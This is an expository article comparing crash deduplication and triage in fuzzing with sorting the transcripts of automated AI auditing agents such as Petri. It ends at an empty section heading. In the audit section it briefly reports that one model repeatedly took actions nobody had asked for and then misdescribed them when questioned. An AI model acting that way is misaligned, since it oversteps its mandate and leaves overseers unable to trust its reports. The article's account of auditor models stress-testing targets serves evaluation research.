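# Crash deduplication and triage in large fuzzing campaigns, compared with sorting the transcripts of AI auditing agents

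## From crashes and transcripts to distinct findings

In fuzzing, a program called the fuzzer tests another program, the target, by running it on a very large number of generated inputs and keeping those that make it fail. This produces failures easily, but many have the same cause. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) fuzzed cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes compiler-generated names, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Nine bug fixes stopped all but about a hundred of those inputs from crashing it. Programmers use the term triage for working out which failures share a flaw, which flaws are serious and what a person should open first.

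People who test language models now have a similar chore. In an automated audit, one model probes another through a long conversation, and a round of audits produces thousands of these conversations, many showing the same behaviour. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word "fuzz" to 1990, so researchers have had decades to develop methods for crash triage and learn where they fail, while audits by AI agents are only a year or two old.

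### What a fuzzer saves

A fuzzer usually starts from a few well-formed sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes it (for example, by flipping some bits), runs the target on the result and records what happened. If the run was interesting by some defined criterion, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the queue of inputs to change further. It may repeat this loop for days.

Fuzzers differ in which inputs they count as interesting. A black-box fuzzer observes only whether the target crashed. A grey-box fuzzer such as AFL, a common baseline in fuzzing research, also records the jumps between blocks of code that an input causes, and it keeps an input that produces a new jump. Fuzzers also differ in what they do after a crash. By default, libFuzzer stops at the first crash, while AFL continues and collects more. Some fuzzers put crashing inputs back among the seeds, which tends to produce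 near-copies of a failure they have already found.

For each crash, the fuzzer saves the input, normally as a file, and a developer can rerun the target on that file to reproduce the failure. The file contains no explanation of what went wrong.

A fuzzer also needs a way to decide whether a run has failed, which Manès and colleagues call the bug oracle. The simplest oracle is the operating system, which kills a program that accesses memory it isn't allowed to. This adds no overhead, but it misses many bugs. If an overflow replaces a pointer with a wrong address that happens to be valid, the program may run to the end and produce a wrong result, and the fuzzer will count the run as a success.

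Sanitizers close part of this gap. They are checks, built into the target by the compiler, that stop it at the first invalid operation. The best known, AddressSanitizer (ASan), keeps a map of which memory the program may access, using one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. It places forbidden strips between objects, marks memory as forbidden once the program has released it, and checks the map before each access. LLVM, the compiler project that maintains ASan, reports in its *AddressSanitizer* documentation that the tool typically halves a program's speed.

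ASan misses some errors. For instance, it places no forbidden strips between the fields of a structure, so it doesn't detect an overflow from one field into the next. But false alarms are rare. According to *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, a report from a properly built program always means a real bug. This makes triage easier, because the people sorting reports rarely have to check whether each one is a failure at all.

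ASan is designed to exit at the first error, because a memory error leaves the program in an inconsistent state and later reports could be misleading. Each run therefore yields one report to sort, about one bad access, even if the same input would have triggered a different bug a moment later.

### One report, line by line

Trail of Bits demonstrate ASan on a program of eleven lines. On line 9 it requests a block of four bytes, and on line 10 it passes the block to a function named `out_of_bounds`. A loop in that function, on line 4, counts from 0 up to and including 4, and line 5 prints the element with that number. The elements have the numbers 0 to 3, so the fifth pass reads one byte too far. ASan stops the program there and prints a report, of which these are the parts that matter:

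| Part of the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x502000000014` | The kind of error, as ASan's best guess, and the address involved. The heap is the memory that a program requests while it runs. |
| `READ of size 1` | The program tried to read one byte. A write would usually worry a security engineer more. |
| `#0 … in out_of_bounds … example.cpp:5:45` | The function that was running, with file, line and column. |
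| `#1 … in main … example.cpp:10:4` | The function that had called it, and the line of the call. |
| `#2` to `#4` | Start-up code, which tells a reader nothing about the bug. |
| `0 bytes after 4-byte region` | The address lies directly behind a block of four bytes. |
| `allocated by thread T0 here`, then `example.cpp:9:16` | The line that requested the block. |

The entries from `#0` to `#4` form the stack trace, which lists the function calls still open at the moment of failure, most recent first. Each entry is a frame. Most grouping methods start from these frames and compare function names or source lines rather than raw memory addresses, which can change between runs even when the bug is the same.

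### Crashing input, crash location and bug

The top frame in this report points to line 5, which correctly prints the element the loop selects. The bug is on line 4, where the loop condition is `i <= 4` but should be `i < 4`. Here the bug is only one line from the reported location, so anyone reading the code would quickly find it.

In a second program from the same guide, the crash is slightly farther from the bug. The program requests a buffer on line 12, releases it on line 13 and passes it to a function named `increment_value` on line 14. ASan stops the program on line 8, inside `increment_value`, but that function is correct. The bug is the order of lines 13 and 14 in `main`. The report helps here because it includes stack traces for the bad access, the release and the original request, and the release trace points to line 13. Without a sanitizer, the distance can be much larger. Manès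 and colleagues describe heap damage that causes no crash until an unrelated part of the program requests memory.

A crashing input is a file that makes the target fail. A crash location is the place in the code where the target stopped. A bug is a flaw in the code that one minimal fix removes. The fuzzer supplies the inputs and the sanitizer supplies the locations, but neither tool records the number of bugs, which is what people want to know.

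It also can't be worked out from the other two. If the second program had another function that used the released buffer, and some inputs reached that function first, the one misplaced release would produce two crash locations. If instead two different parts of the program each released a buffer too early and then called `increment_value`, the program would stop on line 8 in both cases. The two bugs would then share one crash location, and only the frames further down the stack would distinguish them.

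### Two ways to miscount

Overcounting means splitting one bug across several groups, which inflates the bug count. Undercounting means putting several bugs in one group, so some of them may go unexamined.

Overcounting wastes hours of engineers' time. An engineer traces the failure in one group to its cause, finds that the cause is already fixed or on file, and then does the same with the next group. Manès and colleagues cite a case in which a method based on stack traces had split many Internet Explorer crashes into a large number of groups, while another method traced them to a single cause. Engineers can at least notice this waste, because they keep arriving at the same line of code.

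Undercounting gives no such signal. The engineer opens one example, fixes its bug and closes the group, and the other bug in the group stays in the program until a user or an attacker triggers it. If the fuzzer or its owner has deleted the supposed duplicates, the inputs that triggered the other bug are permanently lost. Anyone who kept them can rerun the whole group after the fix to see what still crashes. This check takes little effort and is a strong reason to keep the duplicates.

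Both errors can occur together and cancel out in the total, so a correct count is weak evidence of a correct grouping. In an invented campaign, 1,000 crashing inputs come from three bugs: 900 from the first, 98 from the second and 2 from the third. A tool sorts them into three groups, splitting the first bug across two and putting the other two bugs together in the last group. The count of three is correct, but someone who opens one random input per group will see the first bug twice and has a 2 per cent chance of seeing the third bug.

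The lopsided numbers in that example are realistic. In the cxxfilt campaigns, three bugs had more than 10,000 crashing inputs each, while two others had 2 and 10. Klees and colleagues note that earlier fuzzing studies found similar distributions.

With numbers like these, reading a random sample works badly. If 50 of the 1,000 invented inputs are drawn at random, on average 45 will come from the first bug, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample will include neither input from the third. The size of a group also doesn't show how important its bug is. It mostly reflects how easily the fuzzer's changes trigger the bug, and a bug that two inputs trigger can be as dangerous as one that 30,000 trigger.

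Counting crashing inputs can also mislead people who compare fuzzers. AFLFast, a modified AFL, produced many more crashing inputs on cxxfilt than AFL did, but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs fell just short of statistical significance. Klees and colleagues also warn that, in rare cases, a seemingly trivial increase from 100 crashing inputs to 101 may mean an increase from one bug to two.

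### How an automated audit works

In an automated audit of a language model, an auditor model probes the model under test, called the target, and a judge model scores the result. A person gives the auditor a seed instruction, a short text specifying the situation or behaviour to explore. Despite the name, it has little in common with a fuzzer's seeds. The transcript is the full record of one audit conversation, including tool calls and their results.

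Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) released an open-source tool, also called Petri, for running such audits. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one seed instruction through the process. The instruction asks the auditor to play a user who is unknowingly near the start of a manic episode, and to find out whether the target will go along with the user's plans. The auditor might open with a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The target sees the conversation but not the seed instruction. If the target urges caution, the auditor can return to an earlier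 point and try a softer version, so one transcript may hold several branches. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a few dozen dimensions, such as unprompted flattery, and cites the messages that support each score.

In the first Petri pilot, five auditor models each ran 111 seed instructions against 14 targets, producing 555 transcripts per target and 7,770 in total. Anthropic remarked that reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, often tens of thousands of tokens each, would create "a new bottleneck". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, describes larger rounds, with 2,300 sessions for each model tested.

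These transcripts repeat one another for reasons a fuzzer user would recognise. In the pilot, each seed instruction ran five times against each target, once per auditor. The third-party summary covers about 1,150 scenarios, with two sessions for each. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends running each scenario several times for more confidence in the result. Auditors also have their own habits. Early versions of Petri's auditor kept asking leading questions and building obviously artificial scenes, and its simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats. Two transcripts can therefore look alike because of the auditor, even though the target behaved quite differently in each.

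The transcript corresponds roughly to the crashing input in fuzzing, the message in which the target misbehaves to the crash location, and a tendency of the target that accounts for many transcripts to the bug. Such a tendency counts as one finding, however many transcripts it appears in. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that, in a later round, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

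Crash triage and transcript sorting differ most in their oracles. A sanitizer report almost always means a real error, whereas a judge's score is one model's opinion of a long text, on questions where Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree. A bad score can also come from a failed audit, so Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check first whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, because such scores "reflect noise, not behavior". Someone sorting transcripts therefore has to check whether each failure is real, which ASan already does for most crashes.

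### The order of the work

Manès and colleagues divide crash triage into removing duplicates, setting priorities and minimizing test cases. Minimizing means cutting an input down to the part that triggers the failure. AFL's own tool, for example, sets bytes to zero and shortens the file as long as the target still crashes. It helps at every stage, since a short input is easier to read and to compare. For a large campaign the work has five steps, and each depends on the ones before it:

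1. Define a bug. Two people who disagree on whether two early releases of the same buffer make one bug or two will disagree about every count that follows.
2. Group the failures that share a bug, using stack traces, coverage, an analysis of the cause or the text of the reports.
3. Rank the groups, or the single failures where no grouping is good enough to trust. Different bugs should come up early, and serious ones before harmless ones.
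4. Assign the top of the list to people, and no more of it than their hours allow.
5. Check the result by looking where the method could have gone wrong: inside large groups for a second bug, across groups for the same bug, and among the failures that nobody was going to read.

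## Deciding what counts as one bug and scoring a grouping

Two crashing inputs show the same bug if one minimal fix stops both from failing. Klees and colleagues used this definition to count nine bugs in cxxfilt, and later researchers have adopted it. It works because a fix usually covers more than the input that prompted it. For example, if a program copies names into a buffer that is too short for some of them, a developer adds a length check that handles every overlong name, including those no fuzzer has tried.

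The definition needs the word "minimal" because deleting a whole parser also stops every crash in it, and all of those crashes would otherwise count as one bug. But nobody has a precise test for when a fix is minimal, and Klees and colleagues call the definition of a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer".

The CVE programme, which assigns public identification numbers to security flaws, needs a similar rule because each number should stand for one flaw. Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, a reported bug counts separately if a developer could fix it independently of other bugs, even if the vendor ships several fixes together. An updated rule, which appears in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, covers flaws that affect several products. Products share one number if they share the vulnerable code. They should get different numbers if they don't, or if the people assigning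 the numbers can't tell, so doubtful cases may be overcounted.

These two definitions can give different answers. Suppose two functions pass unchecked lengths to the same helper. One check in the helper would stop both crashes, so they count as one bug under the first definition. But a developer could also add a check to either caller without changing the other, so they count as two bugs under the CVE rule.

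### Labelling inputs by the fixes that stop them

When a program's bugs already have fixes, the definition becomes a procedure for labelling crashing inputs:

1. Collect the fixes and separate any that repair more than one bug.
2. Build the unfixed program with sanitizers and confirm that every input still makes it fail.
3. Apply one fix, rebuild the program and rerun every input.
4. Give each input that no longer fails the label of that fix.
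5. Repeat this for the other fixes, then examine the inputs that have no label or more than one.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) applied patches in this way to label more than 254,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs. They used the labels to test Igor, their tool for grouping crashes by root cause. Klees and colleagues used cxxfilt's version history instead of separate patches. They built 812 successive versions of the program and looked for the one at which each input stopped failing.

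Both methods depend on each code change containing exactly one fix. Klees and colleagues read every change that had stopped a crash and found one that imported a batch of fixes from another copy of the code. They split it into five fixes, which raised their count of bugs in cxxfilt from five to nine. Developers also sometimes spread one fix over several changes, for instance when the first attempt missed some cases, as Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) point out in their paper on *Magma*, a collection of real programs with known bugs for testing fuzzers.

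A crash can also disappear by accident. A program that reads past the end of an array crashes only if it reaches memory it may not access, so an unrelated change that rearranges memory can stop the crash without fixing the bug. Klees and colleagues therefore compiled each version with sanitizers and counted any sanitizer report as a failure. Even so, four inputs stopped failing after changes that had no visible connection to the crash. They did not assign these four to any bug, nor the 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version.

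### When one input triggers two bugs

Suppose an input triggers bug X, and would trigger bug Y if X didn't stop the program first. If only X is fixed, the program fails at Y, and if only Y is fixed, it still fails at X. Neither fix alone prevents the failure, so a procedure that tests each fix separately gives this input no label. If the fixes accumulate, as they do in a project's history, the input gets the label of whichever fix came last. A labeller can catch both problems by saving the sanitizer report from each run as well as whether it failed. If a fix moves the failure to a different function, the input probably involves a second bug.

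Hazimeh and colleagues give an example of one bug triggering another. A function stores the length of a string in a field directly behind a 16-byte buffer, then copies the string into the buffer without checking that it fits. It later divides by the stored length, so an empty string causes a division by zero. A string of exactly 16 characters fills the buffer, and the zero byte that marks its end lands on the stored length and changes it from 16 to 0. The program then divides by zero even though the string wasn't empty.

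Either a check before the copy or a check before the division would stop that crash. The input would get two labels, although the second bug only appears because of the first. ASan wouldn't resolve this, because it misses overflows between fields of the same structure.

Magma avoids this problem by using a different kind of label. For each bug, someone writes down the exact condition that triggers it (here, a string of 16 or more characters) and inserts a test for it just before the faulty code. Magma records the first condition that becomes true and ignores everything afterwards, since the program's state is no longer reliable. The 16-character string correctly gets the label of the unchecked copy. Writing these conditions requires understanding each fix. Hazimeh and colleagues did this by hand for 118 bugs, and report that two undergraduates without experience in software security added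 more than 60 of them in one semester.

### What the labels cost

Jiang and colleagues report that building their analysis tools and labelling the inputs took about 30 human-days, though elsewhere they give the same figure for all of their experiments. Their test set covered 52 CVEs, so the work took at most a little over half a day per CVE. That is little work for a test set that other researchers can reuse, but the fixes for these CVEs already existed, whereas in a new campaign triage has to come before most of the fixes.

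Published labels can also contain errors. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) reused Jiang and colleagues' data to test a tool that uses a language model to group crash reports. The data came with 61 labels. Herter and colleagues merged the labels already known to share a cause and removed one whose inputs all appeared under two other labels, which left 54. They couldn't reproduce any crash for four of these, so they tested the tool on the remaining 50.

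The patch test can still help during a live campaign once the first fixes arrive. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write patches for crashes as fuzzers find them. The system reruns each new crash against its existing patches and files the crash as a duplicate if one of them stops it. After producing a new patch, it also reruns the queued crashes against it. This assumes that the patches are correct. A patch that rejects too many inputs would also stop crashes from other bugs, and the system would discard them as duplicates. Here too, the remedy is to keep the duplicates and rerun them once a person has reviewed the patch.

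Other projects do not try to identify root causes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, counts distinct crash signatures, each made from the type of error and up to three function names. It treats manual analysis of every finding as impractical and accepts that one flaw may produce several signatures. The count is easy to repeat, but it does not measure the number of bugs.

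### Cases that the definition leaves open

People can disagree about the number of bugs even when they have the code and the patches. Jiang and colleagues describe three CVEs in FreeType, a library that draws fonts: CVE-2014-9669, CVE-2014-9663 and CVE-2015-9383. FreeType's six similarly named functions for checking input all contained the same flaw, which could make the program run past the end of a buffer. The patch for the first CVE repaired five of the functions, and the patch for the second repaired the sixth ten days later. The first patch had also missed one aspect of the problem, which nobody noticed until the third CVE, whose patch completed the repair.

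Labelling by patch gives three bugs here, since there are three patches. Jiang and colleagues argue for one, because the same condition causes every overflow. A strict reader of the CVE rule might count six, since a developer could fix any one of the functions without fixing the others.

CVE-2016-10269, in the image library libtiff, has the opposite problem. Igor separated 400 inputs for this CVE into two groups, and when Jiang and colleagues checked the code, they found two different flaws. They think the developer confused the two flaws because the program runs similar functions before both crashes. Magma had listed the CVE as two bugs a year earlier. This supports the split somewhat, but less than it appears to, because the two papers share two authors.

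Crash locations can't reliably show whether two CVEs are the same bug. In the audio tool SoX, two CVEs had different crash addresses and stack traces, but the developer confirmed that they had the same cause. In FreeType, the patches for another pair of CVEs each fixed only part of one flaw. After corrections like these, Jiang and colleagues counted the eight CVEs in their FreeType test program as five bugs.

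The corrections seem reasonable, but the order of events for the three FreeType CVEs is a concern. Igor put their inputs in one group, contrary to the original labels, and Jiang and colleagues then examined the code and decided the labels were wrong. People who recheck labels only where their tool's output differs from them will find the errors that lower its score and miss those that raise it. A fairer check would also include a random sample of cases where the output and the labels match.

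The more useful count depends on its purpose. A manager assigning the FreeType work would want the six flawed functions counted as one bug, because whoever understands the flaw in one can repair them all. Someone checking whether a release is safe would want every function listed, since the first patch left one of them broken for ten days. Whoever runs the triage should write down the counting rule before grouping anything and report disputed cases under both counts.

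### Three scores for a grouping

Once every input has a label, researchers can compare a tool's groups with the true ones, commonly using purity, inverse purity and the F-measure. Herter and colleagues define these measures using N, the number of inputs, L, the set of inputs that belong to one bug, and C, the set of inputs in one cluster. The formulas below are simplified but equivalent, and |L ∩ C| is the number of inputs in both L and C.

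```
purity         = (1/N) × sum over clusters C of:  largest |L ∩ C| for any bug L
inverse purity = (1/N) × sum over bugs L of:      largest |L ∩ C| for any cluster C
F(L, C)        = 2 × |L ∩ C| / (|L| + |C|)
F-measure      = (1/N) × sum over bugs L of:      |L| × largest F(L, C) for any cluster C
```

Purity is the number of inputs from the most common bug in each cluster, summed over all clusters and divided by N. It is 1 if no cluster mixes bugs. Inverse purity is the largest number of inputs each bug has in any one cluster, summed over all bugs and divided by N. It is 1 if all of each bug's inputs are in one cluster.

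Each of these scores is easy to maximise alone. A tool that puts every input in its own cluster has perfect purity, and a tool that puts everything in one cluster has perfect inverse purity. The F-measure is meant to penalise both. For each bug, it uses the cluster that fits best, where a good fit contains most of the bug's inputs and little else.

Suppose a campaign produces 100 crashing inputs, 90 from bug A and 10 from bug B. Grouping 1 has three clusters: one with 60 inputs from A, one with 25 from A, and one with 5 from A and all 10 from B. Grouping 2 puts all 100 inputs in one cluster.

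In grouping 1, the most common bug in each of the three clusters accounts for 60, 25 and 10 inputs, so purity is 95/100, or 0.95. The most inputs from A in any one cluster is 60, and the most from B is 10, so inverse purity is 70/100, or 0.70. The best cluster for A is the first, with F = 2 × 60 / (90 + 60) = 0.80, and the best for B is the third, with F = 2 × 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.80. The F-measure is therefore 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.80.

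For grouping 2, purity is 0.90 because 90 of the 100 inputs come from A, and inverse purity is 1.00. The single cluster has F = 2 × 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.95 for A and F = 2 × 10 / (10 + 100) = 0.18 for B. A has nine times the weight of B, so the overall F-measure is 0.87.

Grouping 2 scores higher, although it puts every input in one cluster. Someone who opens one input from that cluster will probably see A and miss B. In grouping 1, B makes up two thirds of the third cluster, so someone who opens one input from each cluster would probably find it.

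### Why the scores favour common bugs

All three formulas give each input the same weight, so a bug with 90 inputs counts nine times as much as a bug with 10. A tool can therefore lose a rare bug while barely lowering its score. This weighting would make sense for crash reports from users' computers, where a bug with more reports is affecting more people, but in fuzzing the number of inputs is a poor guide to a bug's importance.

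Jiang and colleagues saw such a loss when they tested Igor on five bugs in a libtiff program. Four of the bugs had 100 inputs each, and when they cut the fifth to three inputs, Igor merged it into another bug's group. If Igor had grouped everything else perfectly, purity would have been 400/403, or 99.3 per cent, even though one bug was lost. With 50 inputs, Igor separated the fifth bug correctly. Jiang and colleagues now generate extra inputs for crash locations that have fewer than ten.

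A grouping with high purity can therefore still hide a bug. Herter and colleagues conclude from their high and often perfect scores that developers can read one input per cluster without missing a bug. This is true when purity is exactly 100 per cent, but they round their scores to whole numbers. Their programs average about 23,000 crashing inputs each, so a purity that rounds to 100 could hide a bug with a hundred inputs. Their data also contains a real case like the invented one. On xmllint, a program with eight bugs, a single cluster got a higher F-measure than the 22 clusters they considered more useful.

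Weighting bugs equally helps only with some scores. Herter and colleagues also count, for each bug, how many surplus clusters it occupies (overcounting) and how many other bugs share a cluster with it (undercounting). In the example, A has two surplus clusters in grouping 1, while neither bug has any in grouping 2. Each bug shares a cluster with one other bug in both groupings. These counts again favour grouping 2, because five stray inputs from A in B's cluster count the same as a complete merger. A plain average of the two bugs' F values correctly ranks grouping 1 higher.

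### Counting the bugs that survive

A more direct approach is to calculate how many bugs a person would find by reading one random input from each group. For each bug, multiply together the chances of missing it in every group, and subtract the result from 1. The sum over all bugs is the expected number that survive the grouping:

```
expected surviving bugs = sum over bugs L of:  1 − product over clusters C of (1 − |L ∩ C| / |C|)
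```

In grouping 1, the reader always finds A and has a 10 in 15 chance of finding B, so they find 1.67 of the two bugs on average. In grouping 2, the reader opens one input and finds exactly one bug.

| Measure | Grouping 1 | Grouping 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Inverse purity | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| F-measure | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| F averaged over bugs with equal weight | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Surplus clusters per bug, on average | 1 | 0 |
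| Other bugs sharing a cluster, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs to read, one per group | 3 | 1 |
| Expected surviving bugs, out of 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

Grouping 1 also takes more work, since the reader opens three inputs instead of one. But three random inputs from grouping 2 would include one from B only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for grouping 1. A report should always give the number of groups next to the number of surviving bugs, because a tool can avoid losing any bugs by putting every input in its own group, which saves the reader no work.

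This measure assumes that the reader can identify the bug from one input, which is optimistic for a long stack trace in unfamiliar code. It also needs the same labels as the other scores, so a team can't calculate it during a campaign for crashes that haven't been fixed. They can calculate it on an older version of the same program whose bugs have since been fixed, and use the result to choose a grouping tool before the new crashes arrive.

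## Grouping crashes by stack hash and by coverage

During a live campaign most fixes don't exist yet, so a grouping tool has to use what it can record when the program crashes. Most tools use either the stack trace or the coverage profile, which is the set of jumps between blocks of code (edges) that an input causes. Both methods group crashes with matching records, on the assumption that they have the same cause. Both methods are automatic, but they usually produce far more groups than there are bugs.

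### How to make a stack hash

A stack hash is a short fingerprint of a stack trace. Tools differ in the details, but the usual procedure is:

1. Run the crashing input on a build with a sanitizer and take the stack trace of the invalid access.
2. Delete the frames that belong to the sanitizer, the standard library or the program's start-up code.
3. Replace the memory address in each remaining frame with the function's name and, in some tools, the source line.
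4. Keep the top N frames. N is often between 3 and 5.
5. Compute a hash from these frames and put the input in the bucket for that hash.

For the eleven-line program that read one byte too far, step 2 removes the three start-up frames. That leaves `out_of_bounds` at line 5 and `main` at line 10, and every crash with those two frames goes into the same bucket.

Hashing makes grouping fast. Comparing every pair of the 57,142 crashing inputs from cxxfilt would take about 1.6 billion comparisons, while a tool can compute each hash once and look it up. But hashes only reveal exact matches. If two traces differ in a single frame, their hashes are completely different and don't show that the other frames matched.

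Step 2 can keep a tool from merging different bugs. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which two functions each overflow a different buffer by calling `memcpy`, the standard function for copying memory. The program stops inside `memcpy` both times, so a tool that keeps only the top frame merges the two bugs. If the tool first drops `memcpy` as library code, the top frames are the two faulty functions, and the bugs stay separate. ISP RAS's *libcasr 2.13.0*, a crash triage library from a Russian research institute, contains lists of name patterns for functions to drop. One pattern matches every function whose name begins with `java.lang`.

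Such lists don't solve every case. In *Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue*, alexcrichton (2022) reported that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had filed two unrelated bugs in the Wasmtime project as one. Both were failed assertions. An assertion is a check that stops a program if one of the programmer's assumptions is false. Wasmtime is written in Rust, where a failed assertion runs through about ten library functions before the program ends, so the top frames of the two traces were nearly the same. A maintainer replied that the system already ignored most of those frames. It had instead matched the text of the assertions, which in both cases was only that two values were not equal.

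The maintainer saw no easy remedy, because other crashes with that text may share a bug, and separating them would give projects many duplicate reports. alexcrichton then proposed changing Rust's fuzzing library to give each fuzzing program a stack frame with its own name. But projects often have several fuzzing programs that reach the same bug, and with this change OSS-Fuzz might report that bug once for each program.

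### How many frames to keep

Klees and colleagues show the effect of N with a small example. A function named `format` corrupts a string and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. Now suppose that a second faulty function, here named `trim`, also corrupts a string before it calls `prepare`. Three crashes then have these stacks:

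| Frame | Crash 1 | Crash 2 | Crash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | `output` | `output` | `output` |
| 2 | `prepare` | `prepare` | `prepare` |
| 3 | `format` | `format` | `trim` |
| 4 | `f` | `g` | `h` |
| 5 | `main` | `main` | `main` |

Crashes 1 and 2 share a bug, and crash 3 has a different one. With N = 3, the tool correctly makes two buckets. With N = 5, it also includes `f` and `g`, so it separates crashes 1 and 2 and makes three buckets. With N = 2, it keeps only `output` and `prepare`, so it puts all three crashes in one bucket.

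N = 3 works here because the faulty function is in the third frame. For another crash in the same program, the faulty function might be in the first or sixth frame, but the tool uses the same N for every crash.

No N works if the faulty function returns before the crash, because it is then no longer on the stack. For example, if `f` called `format` and, after it returned, called `prepare`, the stack at the crash would be `output`, `prepare`, `f`, `main`, with `format` missing. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Dhaliwal and colleagues that found the root cause on the stack in 80 per cent of cases. In the rest, keeping more frames only adds functions that don't contain the root cause.

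### What real tools do

There is no correct number of stack frames to hash, so tool developers have chosen different numbers. Apple's CrashWrangler uses one, CERT BFF (a fuzzer from Carnegie Mellon University) uses five, honggfuzz uses seven, and afl-collect, which gathers the results of AFL runs, uses the whole stack.

ClusterFuzz, the system behind OSS-Fuzz, appears to use the top three stack frames. Google's *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz defines the "crash state" as a signature made from the stack trace, without giving a number of frames. But an older guide from Chromium, Google's browser project, shows a report whose crash state lists three. An OSS-Fuzz maintainer confirmed the top three in the Wasmtime discussion in 2022 and said the team planned to revisit the method. According to slides by ISP RAS, however, ClusterFuzz measures how many edits would turn one stack trace into another. Both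 descriptions could be right, since a system can take three frames from each crash and then group crashes whose frames differ slightly.

Jiang and colleagues compared four depths on ten programs with labelled crashes. The table shows purity and inverse purity, in per cent, for three of the harder programs.

| Program | Bugs | Distinct full stacks | 1 frame | 5 frames | 7 frames | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
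| tiffcp | 5 | 20 | 85 / 89 | 88 / 76 | 88 / 67 | 88 / 67 |
| char2svg | 5 | 67 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 14 | 100 / 14 | 100 / 14 |
| xmllint | 8 | 901 | 78 / 59 | 78 / 55 | 78 / 55 | 79 / 3 |

Hashing more frames barely improved purity in these programs, but it split crashes from the same bug into many more groups. On xmllint, going from seven frames to the whole stack raised purity by one point and cut inverse purity from 55 to 3. A likely reason is that an XML parser calls itself for each nested element, so the input's nesting depth changes the stack even when the bug is the same.

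Hashing one stack frame gave the best F-measure in all three programs. The F-measure gives little weight to rare bugs, so this result is weaker support for shallow hashes than it looks. The sampling may also have made deep hashes look worse. Jiang and colleagues kept at most 50 inputs per full stack, which leaves fewer inputs from the common stacks and makes each bug's crashes look more scattered across stacks than they were in the original campaign.

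Their data also support using the whole stack, since only six of 71 pairs of bugs had any full stack in common. Those six pairs still mattered, because a purity of 79 on xmllint means that about a fifth of the sampled inputs were in groups where another bug was more common.

### Function names or line numbers

A stack hash also depends on how much of each frame the tool includes. Insinuator's *How Fuzzers Decide if a Crash is Unique* demonstrates this with a program that has one bug. If the input starts with a digit, the program calls a function that always crashes, and `main` has a separate call for each digit. Honggfuzz recorded 707 crashes and reported ten of them as unique because its hash included the position of the call. If it had hashed only function names, every stack would have contained the same two names, and Honggfuzz would have reported one unique crash.

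A stack hash that uses only function names can group two bugs together when both are in the same long function. But for comparing crashes across versions of a program, it works better than a hash that includes line numbers, since an edit near the top of a file can change the number of every line below it.

Manès and colleagues found that neither choice always works, which is why some tools compute two hashes. The major hash uses only function names and forms large groups. The minor hash adds line numbers and the whole stack, which divides those groups further. The "exploitable" plugin for the GDB debugger computes both, but in Insinuator's test its major hashes also differed between crashes of the same bug, even though the two functions on the stack were the same. It is worth testing such a tool on a few inputs known to be duplicates before relying on it.

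### AFL's rule for a unique crash

AFL compares edges instead of frames. It counts a crash as unique in either of two cases:

- The input executed an edge that no earlier crashing input had executed.
- The input did not execute an edge that every earlier crashing input had executed.

The profile covers the whole run, including everything the program did before it reached the bug, so one bug can produce different profiles, even if it seems reasonable that different bugs would involve different code. Klees and colleagues describe a program that calls a crashing function from two branches, one for inputs that start with the letter "a" and one for all others. AFL reports two unique crashes for this one bug, the first crash it sees and the first crash from the other branch, which contains a new edge.

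The rule also gives an upper limit on how far this can go. Let E be the number of edges in the program, and let k be the number of edges in the first crash. AFL in effect keeps two lists: edges that have appeared in any crash, and edges that have appeared in every crash. Both begin with the same k edges. Each later unique crash must add an edge to the first list or remove one from the second. The first list can grow at most E − k times and the second can shrink at most k times, so:

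```
unique crashes in one run  ≤  1 + (E − k) + k  =  1 + E
```

A single bug in a program with 10,000 edges could thus produce up to 10,001 unique crashes in one run. Few bugs would come near that limit, but it depends on the size of the program, not on the number of bugs in it.

The number of crashes counted as unique also depends on their order. Suppose three inputs reach the same bug, one through edge a, one through edge b and one through both. If the input with both edges comes first, all three count as unique, because each of the others lacks an edge that every earlier crash had. If the input with both edges comes last, it counts as a duplicate, because a and b have already appeared and it lacks no edge that every earlier crash had.

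The same example shows how the rule can miss a bug. As a campaign continues, the first list grows and the second shrinks, so fewer crashes qualify. Suppose a new bug depends only on a number in the input, such as a length, and lies in code that earlier crashes have already executed. Its crash may contain no new edge and include all the common ones. AFL then treats it as a duplicate and doesn't save the input, so nobody can examine it later.

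Insinuator also tested a program in which each of ten branches releases a buffer and a line at the end of `main` releases it again. This time the crash always happened at the same place. Honggfuzz recorded 2,454 crashes and correctly reported one as unique. AFL++, a successor of AFL, recorded 5,571 and reported ten, one for each branch. These programs were built to show the difference, so the results don't measure how often each method fails on real software.

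### Both methods on cxxfilt

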